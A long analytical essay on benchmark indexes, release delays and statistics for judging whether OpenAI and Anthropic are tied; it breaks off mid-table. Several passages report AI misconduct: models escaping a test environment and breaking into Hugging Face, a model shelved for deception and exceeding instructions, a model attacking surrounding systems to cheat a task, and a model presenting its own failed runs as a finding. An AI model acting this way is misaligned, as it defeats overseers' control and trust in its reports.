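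The objection to the timing is fair, but the new versions were probably more accurate than the old one. Anthropic led on AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted new test, and a firm trying to help OpenAI would not have chosen it. Astra also scored higher than both Sol and Fable 5.1 in September on the ECI, which Epoch AI compiles separately.

Epoch AI has since become more confident about that order. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the ECI that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Under this method, Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which it had tied with on version 4.3. The 99% accounts for uncertainty in the scores, but it still depends on Epoch AI's mix of tests being a good measure of capability.

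Artificial Analysis already knew how both models scored when it chose which parts of version 5 to introduce early and when to introduce them. Without doing anything dishonest, it could have introduced the same tests in a different order and had a different leader for a few weeks. A fixed schedule would have avoided most of this problem.

### Comparing scores across versions

A gap on one version of an index can't be compared with a gap on another unless the same models have scores on both. Anthropic led OpenAI by five points on 1 September and by one point on 27 October. It looks as if OpenAI caught up by four points, but something quite different happened:

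| Step | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Version 4, Fable 5.1 against OpenAI's best | +5 |
| Version 5, Fable 5.1 against Astra | −7 |
| Version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 against Astra | +1 |

The new tests lowered Anthropic's score by twelve points relative to OpenAI's, and the release of Opus 5.5 raised it by eight. Neither effect can be seen from the net change in Anthropic's lead, which fell from five points to one. A plot of the gap over time should therefore break the line wherever the tests change and restart it with older models scored on the new version.

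The ECI handles new tests better because it accounts for how hard each one is, but its scores still change when Epoch AI adds results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Astra had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. The gap between them grew by only one point, while on the Artificial Analysis index it moved by seven between versions 4.3 and 5. In November, Epoch AI adopted a new method that shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

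Estimating the tests' difficulty can't correct for an uneven choice of subjects, though. If Epoch AI added ten mathematics tests, models that are unusually good at mathematics would rise.

### Scores near 100%

Saturation makes models look closer than they are. A model that scores 98% is only two points ahead of one that scores 96%, but it makes half as many mistakes. On a job where all 50 steps must succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets each step right 96% of the time. In the formula behind the ECI, going from 96% to 98% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%.

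In Epoch AI's tests with the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the gap between models depends on the difficulty level. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than 90% of runs at the base level, and Astra wins 98%. At the hardest level, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs and Astra 17%, while the other models tested win almost none. Someone who tested only the base level would see a close race. Strong human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest level, so that level can still be used to measure a lot of improvement.

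A stricter scoring rule can also widen the gap between models. Suppose a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly five times in a row, and each try is independent. Models that score 96% and 98% on a single try would then score 82% and 90%, so a gap of two points would become nearly nine. In practice, models tend to miss the same questions repeatedly, so the gap would probably widen less. The strict score is still more relevant to a user who needs reliable answers.

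Models now saturate new tests within months. Claude Opus 5 had led ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%, but the newsletter Latent Space reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it at launch, and 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath. The leader's score on such a test is briefly far above its rivals' scores. Once rivals also reach the high nineties, the scores are effectively tied and stay that way even if the leader keeps improving.

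The same is happening to Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests that brought Astra level in September. Its top score was then 59.1%, but by late November Kan and colleagues were listing it among the saturated benchmarks. It still counts for a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index. As its scores bunch together, it will contribute almost nothing to the gaps between leading models.

### Mathematics and software

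Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 on the ECI combined a strong result in mathematics with a weaker one in software. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics tests alone but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. A software company and a mathematics department could therefore correctly disagree about which model was ahead.

This is part of a wider pattern. After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found a second dimension in benchmark results that sets Claude models apart. The errors of a one-number index are therefore not random. A model that does better on one test than its overall score predicts will tend to do so on a certain group of other tests too. The errors in Ho and colleagues' earlier predictions were consistent with this.

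The mix of tests then determines who leads. Suppose Alder's model scores 170 on software tests and 160 on mathematics tests, while Birch's scores 160 on software and 170 on mathematics. An index with equal numbers of each test puts both at 165. If 70% of the tests are software tests, Alder leads by 167 to 163. Neither index is wrong, because the right share of software tests depends on what the reader wants the models to do.

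Mantell and Stewart give Astra and Opus 5.5 the same score, 171, on a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. The two also tied at 169 on the general index, so their tie depends less on the choice of tests than the one between Astra and Fable 5.1. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on cybersecurity, about what the best closed models scored six or seven months earlier.

### GDPx

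SemiAnalysis chose the eleven fields of GDPx differently from most other tests of work, some of which pick occupations by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues argue that frontier models are too expensive for much of that work, so a test of these models should cover fields where the extra ability pays for itself. They left out government and real estate and included chip design, quantitative trading, materials science and AI research. Fourteen specialist data companies helped write the tasks.

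GDPx's tasks are hard enough to avoid saturation for now. When SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark on 1 November, Opus 5.5 led with 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%, and the newer Gemini 4 Neon was sixth with 10.1%.

Google's position is the clearest example of a tie that depends on the tests. Gemini 4 Neon scores 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra scores nearly twice as high as Neon on GDPx. Many users also admire Neon, and some have called it the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues think these users mostly give it tasks that aren't hard for a frontier model, and judge it by how pleasant it is to work with. That fits the results on Arena, where Google leads and most votes also come from ordinary requests.

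The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is much less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes SemiAnalysis's figures for the alignment tasks, which test whether a model behaves as it should. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. If all eleven fields count equally, alignment accounts for 2.6 points of Astra's 2.9-point lead, and the two models would be almost level on average across the other ten.

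What those tasks measure is also debatable. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asks permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who considers Astra badly aligned, doubts that the score measures alignment in general.

Refusals also affect the ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI use safety classifiers, programs that block requests that look dangerous, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Google's Neon did best in biology, but Kan and colleagues suspect that this is because those two labs' models refuse more of the tasks. They therefore published a second leaderboard that leaves out biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI came first there too, which suggests that its lead doesn't depend only on the alignment tasks.

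Which leaderboard is better depends on the purpose. The one that includes the blocked fields is more useful to a biologist, who gets no help when a request is blocked, however capable the model is. The one without those fields is better for judging how far each lab's research has come.

GDPx and the Artificial Analysis index disagree about first place partly because they give software such different weights. Coding made up a fifth of version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index and makes up a quarter of version 5, but it is only one of the eleven fields in GDPx, and Kan and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra bad at it. In November, the results for the two leading models were:

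| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, top settings | 65 | 62 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | About the same |
| GDPx, all fields | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| GDPx, alignment only | 9.3% | 37.6% |

Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, then a record, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score on release. So the two models were tied on one general ranking, and each led one of the others. None of these results is strong evidence that either lab was ahead overall.

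### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on work that its employees do. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and Astra, then tied for the lead, tied on this work too. Both fell well short of what Epoch AI would accept from an employee.

That trial, in October, covered six models and eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI then checked the work against a list of requirements it would apply to a person's. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model.

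Fable 5.1 and Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but this does not mean they could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

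The failures on individual tasks are more informative than the average. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the models it was studying to so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an employee given the same task made a clean, simple one.

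The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment, though the open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined ones. Tasks that are easy to grade are usually well defined, so a benchmark made up of them would make the leading models look closer to matching an employee than they are.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affected this result. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Had the task been kept and weighted equally, a perfect score on it would have raised Fable 5.1's average from 65% to about 68%. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for measuring progress, as it did when Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, but it can also keep the average low while models take over more of the work.

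With only one attempt at each of eleven tasks, the models could easily differ by several points despite the tie at 65%. Still, the tie is closer to the result on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, where the two models were level, than to the result on version 5, where Astra leads by seven points. Better scores on version 5 may not mean better performance on the kind of work Epoch AI does.

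By the time of Hong's November trial, the top ECI score had risen by five points, about four months of progress at the usual pace. Even so, none of the six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee. All six are therefore tied on that pass-or-fail measure, just as they would be if they had all passed.

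## Does a tie between released models mean the labs are equally capable?

A tie between released models doesn't mean the labs are equally capable, because either lab may have a better model it hasn't released. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had such models for weeks or months, and each model was about four points better than the lab's best public one. That gap was larger than the usual gap between the two labs' public models. But competition now keeps most release delays to a few months, so labs with similar public scores are unlikely to be as much as a year apart.

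### How a delay changes the public gap

Suppose Alder and Birch both improve by 14 ECI points a year, and Alder takes three months longer to release each finished model. That costs Alder 3.5 points in the public ranking. If g is the number of points each lab gains a month and d is a lab's delay in months, then

$$
\text{Alder's public lead} = \text{Alder's real lead} - g\,(d_{\text{Alder}} - d_{\text{Birch}})
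$$

The same extra delay can hide a lead or create one:

| Alder's finished models | Alder's delay | Birch's delay | Public ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points ahead | 1 month | 1 month | Alder leads by 3.5 |
| 3.5 points ahead | 4 months | 1 month | Tie |
| Level with Birch's | 4 months | 1 month | Birch leads by 3.5 |

Long intervals between releases make a lab's position rise and fall, while a long delay before each release keeps it lower all the time. The same delay lowers it more when research is faster. Anthropic's internal models have improved at a rate of 29 points a year on the company's own index since late 2025, and at that rate a three-month delay would lower a lab's position by about seven points.

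### April: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

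Instead, Anthropic let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Its *Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic's rival Google, and mentions more than 40 other organizations.

OpenAI stayed first on the ECI until at least mid-June. Anthropic's own results show how much the public ranking was missing:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
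|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 57.7% | 54.2% | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.1% | 51.4% | 53.1% | 64.7% |
| US Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 95.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.3% | 94.5% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the three labs' released models scored within about four points of each other, but Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 20 points above the best of them. On the olympiad problems, Anthropic's released model was far behind OpenAI's, but Anthropic's unreleased model had caught up. GPQA Diamond shows almost no difference because the test was saturated.

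Memorized answers probably don't explain the software results. When Anthropic removed the SWE-bench problems that the model might have seen in training, the model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The table still exaggerates Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. It leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 58.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so Anthropic's lead on that test was six points rather than almost thirteen. It also compares an unreleased Anthropic model with released models from other labs. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Pro later in April, so it almost certainly had the model already when Anthropic made its announcement. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro tied with Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model Anthropic sold to the public. The two labs' best internal models may therefore have been much closer in April than the table suggests.

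Comparing Anthropic's models with each other avoids this problem. Anthropic scores them on a private version of the ECI that includes many internal tests. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a public model announced nine days later, was one point above it. After allowing for the nine days, Anthropic's best public model was about 4.5 points behind its best internal one, or four months of progress at the earlier pace. Even Anthropic can't measure this gap precisely, because most of the tests in its index are too easy for Mythos Preview.

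A sign of the model's ability also came from outside Anthropic. Mantell and Stewart report that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. That count makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's results as marketing, though other models may have found some of the flaws and the count can't be converted into a benchmark score.

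### June: Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's release on 9 June gave Anthropic its 4.7-point lead over OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's staff had been using a model of the same class since February, so part of that lead had probably existed for months before the release.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. The public version has extra safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026), this happened on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, where Fable 5 still came first. The safeguards can't have lowered its score much on that test, but they would matter more on tests of biology or cybersecurity.

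Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a technique for bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the technique uncover only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

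The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Tom's Hardware attributes this to a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon researchers had flagged. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

Based on early June scores, Anthropic's lead among publicly available models fell from 4.7 points to 1.2 overnight, though neither lab's research had changed. The lead stayed at 1.2 points until July. A leaderboard that still ranked Fable 5 first would have accurately reflected what Anthropic could build, but its top model would have been one that customers couldn't buy.

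The dispute may also lengthen later delays, because Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### August to November: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed some of its training after its models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training. The company held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

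On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra reached that level. Its officials also told reporters that Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model, Seetharaman of Reuters reported.

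OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. For those two days, Anthropic's best public model was two ECI points ahead of OpenAI's, although OpenAI already had Astra, which was two points better than Fable 5.1. It is unclear how long Astra had been that good, because OpenAI was still developing it in August.

Holding back a finished model lowers only a lab's public score, because the lab can still use the model for its own research. If a lab pauses training, it falls behind in actual capability, and its later public scores will correctly show this.

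On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

No benchmark scores for GPT-6.1 Astra are public. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

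Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have kept OpenAI out of first place on the Artificial Analysis index. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, so GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed to score only two points more than GPT-6 Astra to take the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra. But a version of GPT-6.1 Astra that met OpenAI's safety standard might have scored lower than the one it shelved.

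### Does competition make labs release at once?

If every lab had to release its best model as soon as it was ready, public scores would be a good guide to the labs' abilities. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the AI safety group Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders argue that labs have moved closer to this. OpenAI finished the main part of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could now hold back a leading model for seven months without putting itself at too great a disadvantage.

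| Model | First known date inside the lab | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Main training finished, about August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o1 | Early version of the work, November 2023 or before | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Mythos class (Fable 5) | Early version in wide use, February 2026 | June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safety tests under way, by 7 August 2026 | September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |

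The delays seem to have become shorter, but they are measured from different stages of development. The November 2023 date for o1 marks an early research result, long before OpenAI had a finished product, while Astra was close to launch in August. Astra's delay would be longer if measured from the end of its main training.

Labs also have reasons to delay releases even when they face competition. Safety was the stated reason for every delay in 2026. Cost may have contributed to Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, which it offered to partners at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later list prices of Fable 5.1. If those prices reflect what the model cost to run, Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to millions of customers. Keeping a model secret can also help a lab by preventing others from distilling it.

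Buck and Anders expect the pressure to release models to weaken if one lab gets well ahead, for example because AI speeds up its research. A lab that is sure of its lead loses few customers by waiting, and it can use the better model internally. The public ranking would then be least reliable when the real gap was largest. A long tie could mean the leader saw no need to release anything better.

That does not seem to have happened yet. Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on sale within four months, and OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its first warning about the model. Competition has limited the two leading labs' delays but not eliminated them. If one lab's delay can be up to three and a half months longer than the other's, either lab could be ahead by up to about four ECI points while their released models are tied. Astra led Fable 5.1 by only two points in September, which is weak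 evidence about which lab had the better research.

A rough estimate from Buck, who talks regularly to staff at the labs, falls in a similar range. He guesses that working at a lab would be as informative as seeing public news and rumors two and a half months early, and the staff he asked gave similar answers. The estimate covers safety methods and company politics as well as capabilities, and he doesn't think employees currently learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do.

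Much of the information needed to answer this question is private. Outsiders don't know when the labs finished most of their models, how GPT-6.1 Astra scored, or what models Google and OpenAI had in-house when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's internal index doesn't help, because its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. California's SB 53 requires labs to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but these reports don't cover which lab is ahead.

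### Does a close race weaken safety testing?

When a few weeks can decide which lab is in first place, a lab that tests thoroughly risks falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this pressure while also preparing to sell shares to the public. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and days later OpenAI paused some of its work. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the length and rigor of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

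OpenAI's testing before the July incident was incomplete. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test that gave models a very hard hacking task and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A better test might have revealed the problem before Sol's launch, but OpenAI may not have thought of it, and nothing public shows that it skipped the test because of the race.

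OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a planned launch while Anthropic was level with it or close behind on the main indexes. This is good evidence against the strong version of the concern, in which labs release whatever they have. Anthropic provided similar evidence when it withheld Mythos Preview, even though its rules would have allowed a release.

Competition can also favor caution. Freedman argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Government action over a suspected weakness in Anthropic's safeguards left the company without its best product for 18 days, and the risk of a repeat could put off investors. A lab that releases an unsafe model can therefore lose staff, customers and funding to a more careful rival.

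The shelved release is weaker evidence about how a lab would act under heavy pressure. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and ranked first on the ECI, so OpenAI could cancel Astra's successor and still have one of the best models on sale. It released a replacement within about seven weeks. A lab that had fallen eight or ten points behind, with no other model nearly ready, would have much more to lose by rejecting its candidate.

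## How can one test whether the tie is lasting?

To call a tie lasting, one must show that the gap between the labs is small, not just hard to measure, and that it stays small as they release new models. On the ECI, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably within three months of each other in June 2026. But the spread among four of the five leading American labs grew in the first half of 2026, so the leading labs as a group were not drawing together. Public data probably cannot show whether frequent releases keep labs close, because releasing slightly more often has too small an effect to detect.

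### Is the gap real?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen. The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample. For a model that passes a share p of n tasks, it is at most about

$$
SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

If two models took separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

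$$
SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}
$$

In September, Artificial Analysis ran the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% (117 of 198 attempts) and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% (103 of 198). Each score has a standard error of about 6 points. The 7.1-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error of about 8.6 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 24 points.

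This calculation uses 66 tasks instead of 198 attempts because rerunning a task adds little information about other tasks. If all 198 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 5.0 points, and the gap would still not be statistically significant.

The two models took the same tasks, though, which allows a sharper comparison. For each task, subtract one model's pass rate from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, then

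$$
SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}
$$

Suppose that in a single run Astra passes nine tasks that Fable 5.1 fails, and Fable 5.1 passes four that Astra fails. Astra leads by five tasks, or 7.6 points, with a standard error of 5.4. The 53 tasks on which the models agree add no noise to the comparison. The more closely two models' results match from task to task, the smaller the standard error. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of 8.6 points would shrink to 6.1. Astra's lead would become significant only if the correlation were above about 0.8, so checking whether it is significant requires the results for each task.

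### Why repeating the test is not enough

Evaluators often estimate error by rerunning the same tests. If an index stays within 1% over many runs, its score is repeatable, but reruns do not measure the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

Suppose Astra always passes 30 of the 66 tasks, always fails 18, and passes the other 18 half the time. Its average is 59.1%. With three runs, the standard error is 1.9 points from chance variation between runs and 5.1 points from the choice of tasks. More runs would reduce only the first error. After a hundred runs, an evaluator would know Astra's score on these 66 tasks almost exactly but still know little about how it compares with Fable 5.1 on other terminal work.

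The same reasoning gives a rough error for the whole Artificial Analysis index. If test i has weight wᵢ, then

$$
SE_{\text{index}} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,SE_i^2}
$$

The task counts and weights come from Artificial Analysis' description of version 5. If every score is near 50%, the formula gives an error of about 1.5 index points. This leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose ratings don't fit the formula. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt cause 95% of the error. They carry half of the index's weight but have only 308 tasks between them.

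The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or 1.5 if their results are correlated at 0.5. The one-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra in October was well within this error. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in November was between 1.4 and 2 standard errors, so it was probably real.

### When can two models be called equal?

Failing to find a difference does not prove that two models are equal, because a small enough test would fail to separate almost any pair. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest gap that would still count as a tie. The models count as equal within that margin only if

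$$
|\text{gap}| + 1.645 \times SE_{\text{diff}} < m
$$

The whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must therefore lie between −m and m. Each end of the interval has a 5% chance of error.

The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on something that matters. On the ECI, 3.5 points is a natural choice because the top score usually takes three months to rise that far. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR. At that rate, a model 3.5 points ahead could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long.

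Terminal-Bench is too small for a strict test of equality. An evaluator would need about 840 tasks, nearly 13 times the current number, for an 80% chance of showing that two equally good models are within 5 points of each other, assuming the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. The first model had six more successes than the third in 198 attempts each. The benchmark could not show which model was best, or that they were equal.

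### Reading the ECI's intervals

In mid-2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3, with an interval of 158.4 to 170.3. The interval extends about 3 points below the score and 9 above it, compared with only 2 below and 4 above for a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. This is probably because few tests are hard enough to show the upper limit of the newest models' ability.

These intervals are a poor guide to the gap between two models. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, yet its interval is 147.3 to 156.3, so part of that width must be uncertainty about the scale itself. This uncertainty moves many models' scores up or down together and mostly cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

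A better method is to resample the benchmark results, as Epoch AI did for open-weight models, and record the gap in every refit. Epoch AI's 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 also gives a rough error for the gap. Their scores at the time were about three points apart. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard error of the difference was about 1.3 points. The table assumes the same error for the two leading models in June and a correlation of 0.5 for Terminal-Bench:

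| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra over Fable 5.1 | 7.1 | −2.9 to 17.1 | 5 | Undecided |
| ECI in June, GPT-5.5 Pro over Fable 5 | 0.3 | −1.8 to 2.4 | 3.5 | Equal within the margin |
| ECI in October, Astra over Fable 5.1 | 3 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 3.5 | Astra ahead, perhaps by more than the margin |

OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore tied in June, at least on Epoch AI's mix of tests. The October comparison is between two models that were a few weeks old in September, and by late October Opus 5.5 had brought Anthropic level again. A single comparison, however precise, can't show whether a tie lasts.

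### Are the labs drawing together?

Economists who study whether poor countries catch up with rich ones use two measures that also work for labs. One is the spread: the standard deviation of the labs' best scores on a given day, which shrinks if they are converging. The other is whether labs that start further behind gain more. To find out, fit the line

$$
\text{gain}_i = a + b \times \text{starting gap}_i
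$$

If b is positive, laggards gain faster. If b is 1, they close the whole gap over the period.

Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores allow a small trial with five American labs. OpenAI had the best released model at the end of 2025, with 154.7, and on 16 June 2026, with 161.3. The other four were this far behind:

| Lab | Points behind, end of 2025 | Points behind, 16 June 2026 | Months behind, 16 June 2026 |
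|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.3 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic | 5.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| xAI | 7.6 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| Meta | 21.7 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

The apparent strong convergence among the five labs came entirely from one launch, Meta's Muse Spark, which followed a year in which Meta released no frontier model. The standard deviation of the five labs' scores fell from 8.7 points to 5.1, and b was 0.78. When Meta is excluded, the standard deviation instead rose from 3.5 points to 5.8, and b was about zero.

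Measurement error also exaggerates convergence. A lab whose starting score is too low by chance will seem to start far behind and then gain quickly. To avoid this, an analyst can measure the starting gap on half of the tests and the gain on the other half.

#### Which labs count

The answer can depend on which labs are compared. Someone who picked the two leaders in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, and looked back would find that the gap between them had shrunk from 5.1 points to 0.3. Someone who picked the two leaders at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google, would have seen the gap grow from 1.3 points to 6.2. Today's leaders are close to the top by definition, so their past gaps will usually look larger than their present ones.

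The remedy is to choose the labs at the start by a fixed rule, such as including every lab within ten ECI points of first place, and to keep tracking them even if they fall behind or stop releasing models. Under that rule, Meta would not have been in the 2026 comparison, and the scores of the American labs that qualified moved apart.

#### Which tests count

The tests should also stay the same, which is hard to ensure with the Artificial Analysis index because it went through ten numbered versions in 2026, from 4.0 to 5.0.2. Some changes were small, such as a new panel of AI judges, but even these could change a gap of a point or two.

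If enough models have been scored on both versions, an analyst can estimate a formula that converts old scores to new ones. But no such formula works well if the models change order. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on version 4.1 and 50 on version 5, while Astra scored 61 and 57, so a formula that fit both models would have to convert a higher old score to a lower new one. The two versions measure different enough things that the analyst should start a new series. Terminal-Bench 4.1 is an easier case because it keeps the 66 tasks from version 4.0 and changes only the programs that check the answers.

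The comparison should also hold cost equal, for example by recording the best score each lab's models achieve for at most $1 per task and for at most $5 per task.

### How long does a lab stay in first place?

The current leader's stay in first place is unfinished, so its full length is unknown, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. Leaving it out makes stays look too short, because long ones are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting it as finished wrongly treats the last day of data as the day a rival took over.

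From June 2024 to June 2026, the completed stays on the ECI lasted 84, 194, 22, 216 and 23 days, and OpenAI's last had reached 187. If a change of leader is equally likely on any day, the average stay is

$$
\frac{\text{total days observed}}{\text{changes of leader}} = \frac{726}{5} \approx 145 \text{ days}
$$

Leaving out the unfinished stay would give 108 days. With only five changes, the 95% interval for the average is very wide, from about two to fifteen months.

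The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for such data, makes no assumption about when changes are likely. It takes the stays in order of length and, each time one ends, multiplies the estimate by the share of remaining stays that continued. Three of the six stays ended by day 84, so 50% lasted longer. OpenAI's stay was still unfinished at day 187, so the calculation drops it there. One of the remaining two ended on day 194, which halves the estimate to 25%.

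The average does not show the contrast between OpenAI's long stays in the lead and its rivals' short ones. Frequent changes of leader between equally strong labs would not produce this contrast. The analyst should also set a minimum length for a stay, such as 14 days, or Anthropic's two days ahead of OpenAI in September would count as two changes of leader.

### Do releases cause the closeness?

The obvious test is to compare the gap before and after each release, but it is nearly useless. A trailing lab's new model narrows its gap on the day it comes out, whether or not frequent releases keep labs close over time. The useful comparison is between whole release cycles. An analyst would take a lab that changed its cadence, find how its average gap to the top changed, and subtract the change for labs that kept theirs:

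$$
\text{effect} = \Delta\,\text{gap}_{\text{changed cadence}} - \Delta\,\text{gap}_{\text{same cadence}}
$$

Several other causes could still mislead the analyst:

| Other cause | How it misleads | What helps |
|---|---|---|
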